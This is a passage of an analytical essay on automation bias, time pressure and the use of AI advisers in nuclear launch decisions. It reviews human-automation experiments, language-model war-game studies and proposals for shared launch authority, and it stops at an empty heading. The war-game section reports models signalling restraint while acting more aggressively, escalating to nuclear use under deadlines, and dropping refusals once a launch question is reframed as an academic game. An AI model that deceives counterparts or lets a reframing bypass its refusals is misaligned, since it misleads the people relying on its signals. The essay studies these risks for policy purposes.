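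Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the civilians', and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The figures do not support this conclusion. Aversion here means rejecting correct advice, and only about half of the advice was correct, so 44.4 percent of all trials is nearly 90 percent of those with correct advice. Since the cadets' initial answers were usually right, most of them must have already agreed with the correct advice and had no reason to change their answers. The calculation seems to count this agreement as aversion. A true rate would include only trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

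The comparison is encouraging about military users, but it does not prove that training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. Each participant also decided alone and always gave a first answer, so the experiment could not test errors of omission or show what happens when an officer has to persuade colleagues that the machine is wrong.

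### What a shorter deadline does

The aircraft experiments do not isolate the effect of time, because the rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft people could see. Other researchers have varied the time limit itself, and their results differ.

Some early experiments suggested that a deadline could improve how people use a reliable automated aid. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looking for targets in simulated drone images depended more on an aid when they were in a hurry, which helped them when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises similar work from 2009. People with enough time showed algorithm aversion, tending to ignore a reliable aid and doing worse than it would have done alone, while hurried people followed the aid and did at least as well as it would have alone.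 In a simulation of missile strike planning, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, also found that people used the automation more often under time pressure, though how they solved the problem did not change significantly.

Later experiments found less benefit. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure reduced correct answers from 90.4 to 83.7 percent, mainly because people missed more target objects. They did slightly worse with an automated aid than without one.

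*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that haste makes people follow bad advice. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a weaker but acceptable one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. In an experiment with 316 people, some worked without a timer, while others had a 60-second countdown for each patient. The clock turned red when the time ran out, but participants could keep working.

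| Help from AI | Accuracy, without and with timer | Seconds per patient, without and with timer | Poor advice followed, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | Not applicable |
| Advice shown first | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

The AI improved accuracy most when people were short of time. The timer lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points among people without AI, but by only about three among those with it. However, people who saw the advice first followed 59 percent of the poor recommendations with the timer, compared with 41 percent without it. (Some would have chosen the same medicine on their own.) An organisation that measured only average accuracy would conclude that the system worked well under time pressure, and would not notice that its staff were catching fewer of the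 machine's mistakes.

In another experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off for the same people and found no significant rise in overreliance. But people who had worked with the timer on kept working fast after it was turned off. If officers react the same way, years of rehearsing six-minute nuclear conferences could lead them to hurry in a crisis that allows an hour.

Two recent experiments found that time pressure increased reliance on the machine without making people significantly more likely to accept its errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. After giving a first answer, participants saw the decision of a facial recognition system they knew was 92.3 percent accurate. The system's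 help improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces only briefly. But the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the researchers had little chance of detecting a difference in how often people accepted them.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one about 7 percent of the time, and time pressure did not make this more likely. When it happened under time pressure, though, their final estimates were further from the truth.

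This task shows that people can partly follow a machine, which a count of changed answers cannot measure. Researchers often express the machine's influence as a weight:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a missile warning is real, and software then puts it at 80 percent. If the officer settles on 50 percent, the weight on the advice is 0.5, meaning the software influenced the final estimate as much as the officer's own judgment did. Using a related method, Rosbach and colleagues found that an AI's estimate influenced pathologists nearly as much as their own first estimate, and that its influence was greater under time pressure. An officer who moves from 20 to 50 percent has not accepted the machine's assessment, but may now report medium confidence in an attack instead of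 none.

The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues, who found that when people had already given their own answer, cutting the time to reconsider it usually made them rely on the AI less. Both sets of results could be explained if hurried people tend to keep the first answer they have, which is the machine's if its advice came first and their own if they had to answer before seeing it.

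### Judging before seeing the advice

If that explanation is right, officers should assess a warning before they see the software's assessment. Rieger and Manzey found some support for this. A shorter time limit harmed luggage screeners' performance when they saw the machine's advice before inspecting the X-ray, but not when they inspected the X-ray first.

Under time pressure, participants in the alien experiment took 55 seconds per patient when they answered before seeing the AI's advice and 41 seconds when they saw the advice first. If a three-minute missile assessment grew by the same proportion, it would take about four minutes, leaving the president one minute less to decide. Answering first raised accuracy on hard questions from 55 to 70 percent among the participants most inclined to overrely on the AI, while the rest did about equally well either way.

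Explaining the machine's reasoning is another common remedy, but it also takes time. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people took four times as long over their second decision when the AI's advice came with a written explanation as when it came with none. At that ratio, someone who would spend 15 seconds on a bare recommendation would need a minute for one with an explanation, which is all the time Blair's timeline allows for briefing the president on the options. Clearer explanations also don't remove the effect of a deadline. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports an experiment in which people had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. More transparent advice improved their decisions, but the shorter limit did as much harm as it did with less transparent advice.

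People also examine advice less closely when it confirms what they already think. In the experiment on explanations, people took 54 percent as long to make their second decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. During a crisis, a warning team that already expected an attack might spend little time checking a machine's report that one had begun.

In missile warning, the safest answer may be that nobody knows yet. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid to be accurate. When money depended on the answer, people did decline to judge more often, and those who could choose whether to see the advice asked for it less often. An officer whose screen shows the machine's assessment automatically cannot choose whether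 to see it.

### Whether a second person helps

Requiring two people to approve a decision seems an obvious protection against one person's automation bias. If each hurried person follows poor advice 59 percent of the time, as in the alien experiment, and the two judge independently, both will follow it about 35 percent of the time. At least one would object in the other 65 percent of cases. A single person working without a timer avoided the poor advice slightly less often, 59 percent of the time.

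Evidence suggests that people who work together do not judge machine advice entirely independently. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were just as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. Crew members look at the same instruments, and each may assume that the other has checked them. One person's silence can then look like agreement. So requiring more people to approve an action spreads formal authority but may not reduce the machine's influence.

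In the same study, instructions made more difference than adding a second person. People whom the researchers had told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who had received no such warning. In other flight simulations, people who were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions or for overall performance showed less automation bias. A second officer would probably be more useful with a separate source of data and the specific job of looking for reasons to doubt the alert, but would still need time to look.

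### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Two well-known military accidents show why commanders cannot solve the problem by telling crews to always or never trust the machine. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which had been fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own wrong judgment. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the plane climbing, although crew members had reported it descending.

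Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. Aversion may not be quite the right description, because someone who reads a rising altitude as a falling one has misread the machine's output rather than decided to distrust it. The crew expected an attack, and some of them seem to have seen one in data that showed the opposite. More accurate software would not have helped, because the data were already correct.

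During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn write that both accidents had several contributing causes, including failures in the Patriot's automated tracking, failures in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Individual operators' automation bias is only part of the explanation, since their organisation had already decided how much to trust the machine.

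The airliner might have been saved if the Vincennes crew had trusted its data more, and the two military aircraft if the Patriot crews had questioned theirs. The crews could not know in advance which situation they were in. Someone on the Vincennes could have discovered the mistake by rereading the altitude. A Patriot crew that reread its screen would have seen the same wrong classification, so it needed information from elsewhere, such as a radio call to an air controller who knew where friendly planes were flying.

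### What a hurried approval is worth

A person who approves a machine's recommendations improves on the machine only by stopping more wrong ones than right ones. If the machine is right with probability *q*, and the person stops a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *r* of its right ones, approval increases accuracy when

(1 − *q*) × *c* > *q* × *r*

In an experiment by Hua and colleagues, a facial recognition system was right in 72 cases out of 78, and participants' final answers were on average less accurate than the system's. A person who caught half of the system's six errors would improve on it only by overturning fewer than three of its 72 correct decisions. Improving on a machine becomes harder as the machine becomes more accurate. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the person must be more than 99 times as likely to stop a wrong recommendation as a right one.

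Even so, human approval can be worthwhile, because a mistaken attack may be worse than a missed one. Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 attacks, ten of them wrongly. A hurried officer stops 41 percent of the wrong ones, as in the alien experiment with advice shown first, and also stops 10 percent of the right ones. That prevents about four mistaken attacks and blocks 99 correct ones. Accuracy falls from 99 percent to about 90 percent, but the officer's approval is still worthwhile if a mistaken attack is more than about 24 times as bad as a missed one.

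A mistaken nuclear launch would easily meet that condition, especially for a country whose submarines could still retaliate after a real attack. The case is much less clear for a ship or an air defence battery with a missile approaching, because refusing to fire at a real missile could kill the crew.

In the same example, about six mistaken attacks still go ahead, each with an officer's approval. The approval shows that somebody had the right to refuse, but it is weak evidence that the target was correct. An official who reads that a human approved every strike learns little unless the record also shows how long each person had, what information they could see besides the recommendation, and how often they refused. A low refusal rate alone could mean either that the machine was excellent or that nobody was checking its recommendations.

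Hurried approval also raises the question of blame. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish between people who follow a machine's advice without looking at readily available evidence against it and people who follow it despite knowing of such evidence. They think failing to look may amount to negligence. That judgment is fair when the operator had time to look. But if a commander requires a decision every minute and checking the evidence takes five minutes, the operator cannot check it before each decision. The operator has formal authority over each decision, but the commander who set the pace has largely determined how many of the machine's mistakes get through.

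## Language models as crisis advisers

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give broader advice than a program that scores a missile warning or ranks targets. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that they could summarise documents for leaders, predict an adversary's moves and propose options. In one example, the American command in Europe gives a model data about recent Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Russia. A leader could also ask the model to argue for or against an option.

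Analysts already summarise reports and predict what an opponent will do, planners draft options, and advisers argue about them. A language model adds another source of advice if the leader keeps listening to these people, but if the leader relies on the model and stops asking them, fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake or object.

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop on an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered technology and regional experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could recommend military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts wanted to know how the assistant worked before trusting it, and to compare its recommendations with those of the human experts in the room. The assistant became "just another voice in the process" and could slow the decision down. This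 suggests that senior officials would not simply hand their work to software, at least when they have time for questions, and a blockade allows far more time than a missile attack.

### Payne's simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two imaginary states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army.

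Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then signaled to the opponent what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw only descriptions of the options, not the scale from −95 to 1,000 on which Payne ranked them.

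The side that took the more aggressive action in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also built in accidents. When a model took any nuclear step, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing its action with one up to three steps more severe. The opponent could not tell that the escalation was an accident.

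Payne could measure deception by comparing signals with actions. At the lower end of the scale, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. In the middle range, which includes nuclear threats and limited nuclear strikes, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than its signals, and its opponents failed to adjust. A model with this skill could help a leader bluff but would also make that leader's promises of restraint harder to believe.

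### Games with a deadline

In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side holding more territory won. The wins and losses in the table exclude the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached a threat of strategic attack or higher | Reached strategic attack |
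|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) | 64% | 36% | 14%, by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |

GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. It lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one. Its median highest action rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale. A score of 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 lies between threatening to destroy major cities and giving a final warning before doing so. In the last turn of a 15-turn contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 chose a limited nuclear strike and won, after writing in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

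Claude lost partly because it based its predictions of GPT-5.2's behaviour on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint. With one turn left in a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory and interpreted an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of its opponent's weakening resolve. It expected a nuclear test or a remote explosion at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won. A leader who relied on such a model could get accurate forecasts of an opponent's behaviour for weeks, then a wrong one when the opponent ran out of alternatives.

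The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the scenarios also differed in other ways. According to the instructions for one deadline scenario, the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate". According to those for another, defeat would destroy the state's political system and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of time and such content. But he reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained even in the first-strike scenario during early rounds without an enforced deadline, which supports his explanation. The sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would have come in deadline games only about 3 percent of the time.

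A deadline in these games also differs from a short decision window. It limited how many turns remained, but the models went through the same steps in every turn, so they had just as much opportunity to think. Their position resembled that of a president who has time to hear advisers but believes that silo-based missiles will soon be lost. Faster analysis would not relieve that pressure, because it comes from the belief that waiting means losing.

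### What the 95 percent figure counts

News coverage of the study focused on the figure of 95 percent, but accounts differ on what it measures. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports it as the share of games in which a model used nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports it as the share with nuclear threats. Payne's paper contains both figures. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, and in 95 percent at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets.

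However, the paper counts every action ranked above tactical use as having reached that level, even when the action is only a threat to destroy cities and nobody fires a weapon. The true share of games with nuclear use could therefore be lower than 95 percent. Nuclear use certainly made up a much smaller share of individual choices. Payne counts 28 choices at or above the tactical level after which play continued. Even if both sides had also made such a choice in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 choices, or about 11 percent.

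Strategic attack was rarer still, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a series of tactical strikes, and the accident rule turned each into a strategic attack.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating option they chose was returning all forces to their original positions, which they did 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming, but the rules gave the models little reason to concede, since the less aggressive side generally lost ground. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) overstate the findings in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* when they write that the research "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons. Researchers who set up the task differently got very different results, even from the same model.

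### One model, several answers

Earlier studies had raised the concern that models escalate. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions. According to a brief by Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, all five models escalated, in some cases to using nuclear weapons. The most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained on human feedback, a method in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly.

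Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the humans, but another researcher quotes a weaker claim from the paper, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) reports the opposite pattern in a game at George Mason University in December 2023. The human council used proactive and at times aggressive tactics against China, while the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive. This was a single game, but it is a reason not to assume that models are always more aggressive than people.

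Two studies from August 2026 put models in a role closer to that of an adviser. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise one side in the last round of a board game about a scarce resource. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and the instructions included the line "Your leadership expects you to WIN." In the English runs, GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when its side was winning comfortably. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing and in none when it was level or ahead.

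Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when it was ahead. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 percent, although the prompt was in English in both cases. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real nuclear states in 76 crisis scenarios. The models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. The models recommended nuclear threats or use about three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues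 note that some differences of this kind may be appropriate because states have different nuclear strategies.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear force |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a state for up to 40 turns | Reached tactical use or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leads a state for up to 12–20 turns | Reached tactical use or higher in 100% of games |
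| Touchent | Advises a side that must win and faces no retaliation | Launched in 100% of runs in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommends one of five options to a real state | Recommended use in under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because a long game has more chances for escalation. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of turns would do so at least once in about a quarter of 15-turn games. The rest probably comes from differences in instructions, stakes and scoring. Payne's and Touchent's games rewarded winning, while Jensen and colleagues set no goal and did not score any answer as correct.

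A government could not learn from any of these tests how its own system would advise a president. It would have to test that system with the instructions and documents its staff would use, and test it again whenever they switched to a newer model. The results also show that effective authority could shift to the officials who prepare those instructions and documents. An official who adds a sentence telling the model that leaders expect to win may influence its advice more than anyone who speaks in the meeting, and the leader may never see that sentence.

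### An adviser in place of a staff

A leader who can get capable advice privately from a language model needs help from fewer people. Planners and lawyers now draft new nuclear options and the legal arguments for them. If a model could do that work, fewer officials would hear of a new option before the president gave an order.

Using a language model to prepare the case for an order matters most when no attack is under way, because officers' questions are then the main check on the president. A president who had rehearsed those questions with the model could have a persuasive answer to each, and the officers would have only minutes to find the weak point in a case that took hours to prepare.

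AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to follow a machine's advice against it. That may well be true, but a model can concentrate authority just by giving leaders reasons for what they already want to do, because they then no longer need to persuade their staff.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so an aide can select one that supports a preferred option. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times. All five answers agreed in only 43 percent of the escalation cases, and in 24 percent the five included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. In that 24 percent, an aide who wanted support for a nuclear threat could have repeated the question until the model recommended one, and shown the president only that answer.

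A model may refuse to help, as an official might. Touchent found that several models would not answer when he asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal that disappears when the user rewords the question is a weak check on a determined leader. An official who refuses can also warn a colleague, as James Schlesinger warned the military in 1974. Software can give such a warning only if somebody designed it to, and a leader could choose a product without that feature.

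Some agencies around the leader would lose more influence than others. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agency that builds and owns the system to gain power in a crisis, and they think the best-funded agencies, such as the Department of Defense, are likely to have the most capable systems. If Strategic Command, whose head already briefs the president in a nuclear emergency, also ran the president's AI adviser, the commander's advice and the AI's might rely on the same data and assumptions.

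### A model assigned to object

A language model could also supply some of the dissent that is lost in rushed decisions. Groups under time pressure tend to cut off members who disagree, and a junior official may stay silent to protect a career. A model doesn't face that risk and can write an opposing case in seconds. The experts at Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop thought an AI system could challenge a preferred strategy and suggest options that nobody had considered.

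According to AI Frontiers, leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and many of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days. Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. In a shorter crisis, a model could present the first proposal together with the case against it.

Adding a language model to three human advisers would give the leader an opposing argument, but the leader would still need time to hear it. If each speaker took 30 seconds, the seven minutes in Blair's timeline would allow two rounds of questions and answers instead of three.

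An assigned objection also carries less information than a sincere one. Suppose an experienced officer objects to 60 percent of false warnings and 10 percent of real ones. That officer's objection should multiply the leader's odds that a warning is false by six. A model instructed to object every time will object to real and false warnings alike, so its objection should not change the odds. It can help only by pointing to something that people can check, such as the lack of radar confirmation for a satellite report. If it is given the same faulty data as everyone else, it may find nothing useful.

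People could also defer to the model instead of arguing with it. One workshop participant compared having an AI system in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that under time pressure even very experienced experts might go along with a system they believed to be superior, a group version of automation bias. Showing the leader several answers from the same model might reduce that risk by revealing when the model is inconsistent. But the answers could agree and still be unwise. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini was the most consistent model in escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

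A language model used to raise objections, even very good ones, does not add anyone whose agreement the leader needs, and the leader can ignore it or switch it off. It spreads authority only if it helps the human advisers speak up, perhaps because an official finds it easier to support an objection than to be the first to raise one.

### Experiments with people

Whether officials would behave that way is mostly guesswork, because few published experiments have had people manage an international crisis with a language model's advice. Payne's models played the leaders themselves. Touchent and Jensen and colleagues collected recommendations but did not give them to anyone, and Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts reacted to a hypothetical assistant. Rautenbach (2025) observes in *Play to prevent* that much of what people believe about AI in nuclear decisions rests on theory and historical analogy.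 He calls for war games simple enough to repeat dozens or hundreds of times, in which only some of the human players have AI support.

Researchers could use such games to measure the concentration of authority directly. They could give some teams no model, some a model that recommends an action and some a model that argues against the leader's preference, and then vary how much time each team has. They could record whether each team escalated, and also how many members spoke, how many changed the leader's mind and whether anyone who doubted the warning said so.

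The choice of players would also affect the results. *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (Johnson, 2026) argues that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will treat machine advice differently from leaders who hold firmly to a doctrine. Averaging over many players could hide that difference, which matters because under sole authority the decision belongs to one president.

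## Sharing launch authority and lengthening the window

A language model can add arguments to a launch decision, but requiring the president to get another person's agreement would take a change in the rules. American lawmakers and scholars have proposed such changes since the early 1970s, mostly for first use, which means using nuclear weapons before an enemy does. Other proposals leave the president's authority unchanged and are meant to give the president more time to decide.

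### Who would have to agree

The most demanding proposal, a bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would bar the government from spending money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike, according to LegiPlex's *Edward Markey 2025-2026 Regular Session*. Its sponsors call launching first "an obvious act of war", Knight-Boyle reports, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

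Congress can act quickly when almost everyone agrees, as it did in declaring war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, fears that one chamber might authorise a nuclear first strike while the other refused, and that an adversary would attack rather than wait for the outcome. Wellerstein doubts that anyone who supports these bills expects Congress ever to say yes, which would in effect make them bans on first use. But he also notes that members of Congress have often been more warlike than the president, so the requirement might restrain a president less than its sponsors hope.

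In 1975, Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that first use require majority approval from a smaller group, made up of congressional leaders and the senior members of both parties on the committees for defense, foreign affairs and atomic energy. His list has 14 posts, so eight members could approve a strike even if the other six could not be reached. Gathering that many people might take an hour or more, which is usually feasible before a first strike but not when a missile is incoming.

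Other proposals add officials from the executive branch. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman want the defense secretary to certify that an order is valid, meaning that it came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it is lawful. Each could name a designee, so one missing official would not block the order. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would have the defense secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order is both valid and legal. Singh would rather require the two officials to concur than involve Congress. The president would still make the decision and would gain political and legal cover, and military officers would not have to judge an order's legality on their own.

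Certifying that a launch order is legal is a weaker check than consenting to it, because a lawful order can still be terrible. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, told Knight-Boyle that in a war with Russia, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans, although someone would have to show that it would.

Wellerstein describes a proposal by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists. It would require the president to get agreement to a launch from the first two officials in the line of succession, usually the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The president can dismiss a defense secretary who refuses, but cannot dismiss either of these officials. If the president died, the vice president would take over and would need the agreement of the next two officials in line. If nobody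 could reach those officials within a reasonable time, authority would revert to the president alone.

The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Proposal | Who must act besides the president | When it applies | Time needed | If someone cannot be reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu bill | Both houses of Congress | First use | A day or more | No first use unless enough members can vote |
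| Stone's committee | Eight of 14 congressional leaders | First use | An hour or more | Other members can form the majority |
| Betts–Waxman certification | Defense secretary and attorney general | All use except under enemy attack | Minutes to hours | A designee acts |
| Simple two-person rule | One named official, often the defense secretary | All use | Minutes | No launch |
| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | Next two in the line of succession | All use | Minutes | The president decides alone |

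### What a second judgment is worth

In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared ways of organising people who sometimes make mistakes. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one reviewer's approval is enough. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects than polyarchies but reject more good ones. A two-person rule makes the decision to launch nuclear weapons a hierarchy, while giving several commanders advance permission to launch makes it more like a polyarchy.

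Suppose that each person wrongly approves a launch in 10 percent of false alarms and rightly approves one in 90 percent of real attacks. If two people judge independently and both must agree, they launch in

0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of false alarms

0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of real attacks

The rule lowers both rates by nine percentage points, so it is worth having if false alarms are more common than real attacks and a mistaken launch is at least as bad as a failure to launch. Missile warning systems have produced several false alarms and have never detected a real nuclear attack. A country with submarines can retaliate later if its leaders fail to launch in time.

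Now suppose that both people rely on the same AI display, and that it misleads both of them in 5 percent of false alarms. Each person's total error rate is still 10 percent, so in the remaining false alarms each makes mistakes of their own at a rate *e*, where

0.05 + 0.95 × *e* = 0.10

This gives an *e* of about 5.3 percent. The chance that both approve a launch in a false alarm is then

0.05 + 0.95 × *e*² ≈ 5.3%

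The second person now stops only about half of the first person's mistaken launches, instead of nine out of ten. Adding more people barely helps, because the display still misleads everybody in 5 percent of false alarms. The table shows results for other rules under the same assumptions. The last column is calculated on the assumption that people judge real attacks independently.

| Who must approve | Launches in false alarms, separate information | Launches in false alarms, shared display | Launches in real attacks |
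|---|---|---|---|
| President alone | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Either of two people | 19% | 14.7% | 99% |
| Both of two people | 1% | 5.3% | 81% |
| President and two others | 0.1% | 5.0% | 73% |
| President and at least one of two others | 1.9% | 5.5% | 89% |
| Any two of three people | 2.8% | 5.8% | 97% |

If each official had separate information, requiring the president and at least one of two other officials to agree would prevent about four-fifths of mistaken launches and block almost none of the justified ones. Letting any two of three people authorize a launch, as Russia is believed to do, would prevent more mistaken launches and block fewer justified ones than leaving the decision to one person. But two officials could then start a nuclear war against the president's wishes, unless the rule also required the president's approval.

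Sharing authority therefore works well only if the people who share it have independent information, though their sources need not be equally good. If the president wrongly approved a launch in 10 percent of false alarms and the second official did so in 20 percent, but their mistakes were independent, the pair would launch in 2 percent of false alarms. Two people who were each more accurate than that official but shared the faulty display would launch in 5.3 percent.

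Deference would raise the risk of a mistaken launch about as much as the display would. If the second official followed the president half of the time and judged independently the other half, the two would launch in 5.5 percent of false alarms. War room staff could reduce that risk by asking the second official for an assessment before the president gives one.

### When the second official cannot be reached

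Knight-Boyle's main practical objection to a two-person rule is that the second official might be dead, ill or out of contact in a crisis, or might disagree with the president, leaving the United States unable to respond. If the official were unreachable 30 percent of the time, the two-person rule in the example would lead to a launch in only 57 percent of real attacks. An enemy might also try to kill the official first.

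Wellerstein suggests that shared authority could revert to one person under conditions set beforehand. An enemy would then gain much less by killing the second official, because the president could still act. With reversion, the two-person rule would produce a launch in about 84 percent of real attacks and 3.7 percent of false alarms. The false-alarm figure is higher than the 1 percent for two people who can always be reached, but much lower than the 10 percent for a president alone.

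Another solution is to have a substitute. If either of two officials could give consent, with no reversion, and each was out of reach 30 percent of the time, a launch would follow in about 78 percent of real attacks and 1.4 percent of false alarms. Compared with reversion, this would more than halve mistaken launches but leave a few more real attacks without an immediate response.

The conditions for reversion would need careful drafting. If presidents could declare the vice president unavailable themselves, the rule would not restrain them. The officers in the war room could instead start a clock, call every number they had and tell the president when the time ran out. That would give the officers some authority in practice over whether the vice president took part.

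The Betts–Waxman plan includes an exemption for enemy attacks. If a warning alone is enough to trigger such an exemption, a false alarm would remove the extra check when it is most useful. The check would still guard against a president who wants to start a nuclear war, but not against a mistaken response to a false warning. The exemption also gives effective authority to whoever declares that an attack is under way, which could include the people who set the alert threshold in the warning software.

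### The case for a single decider

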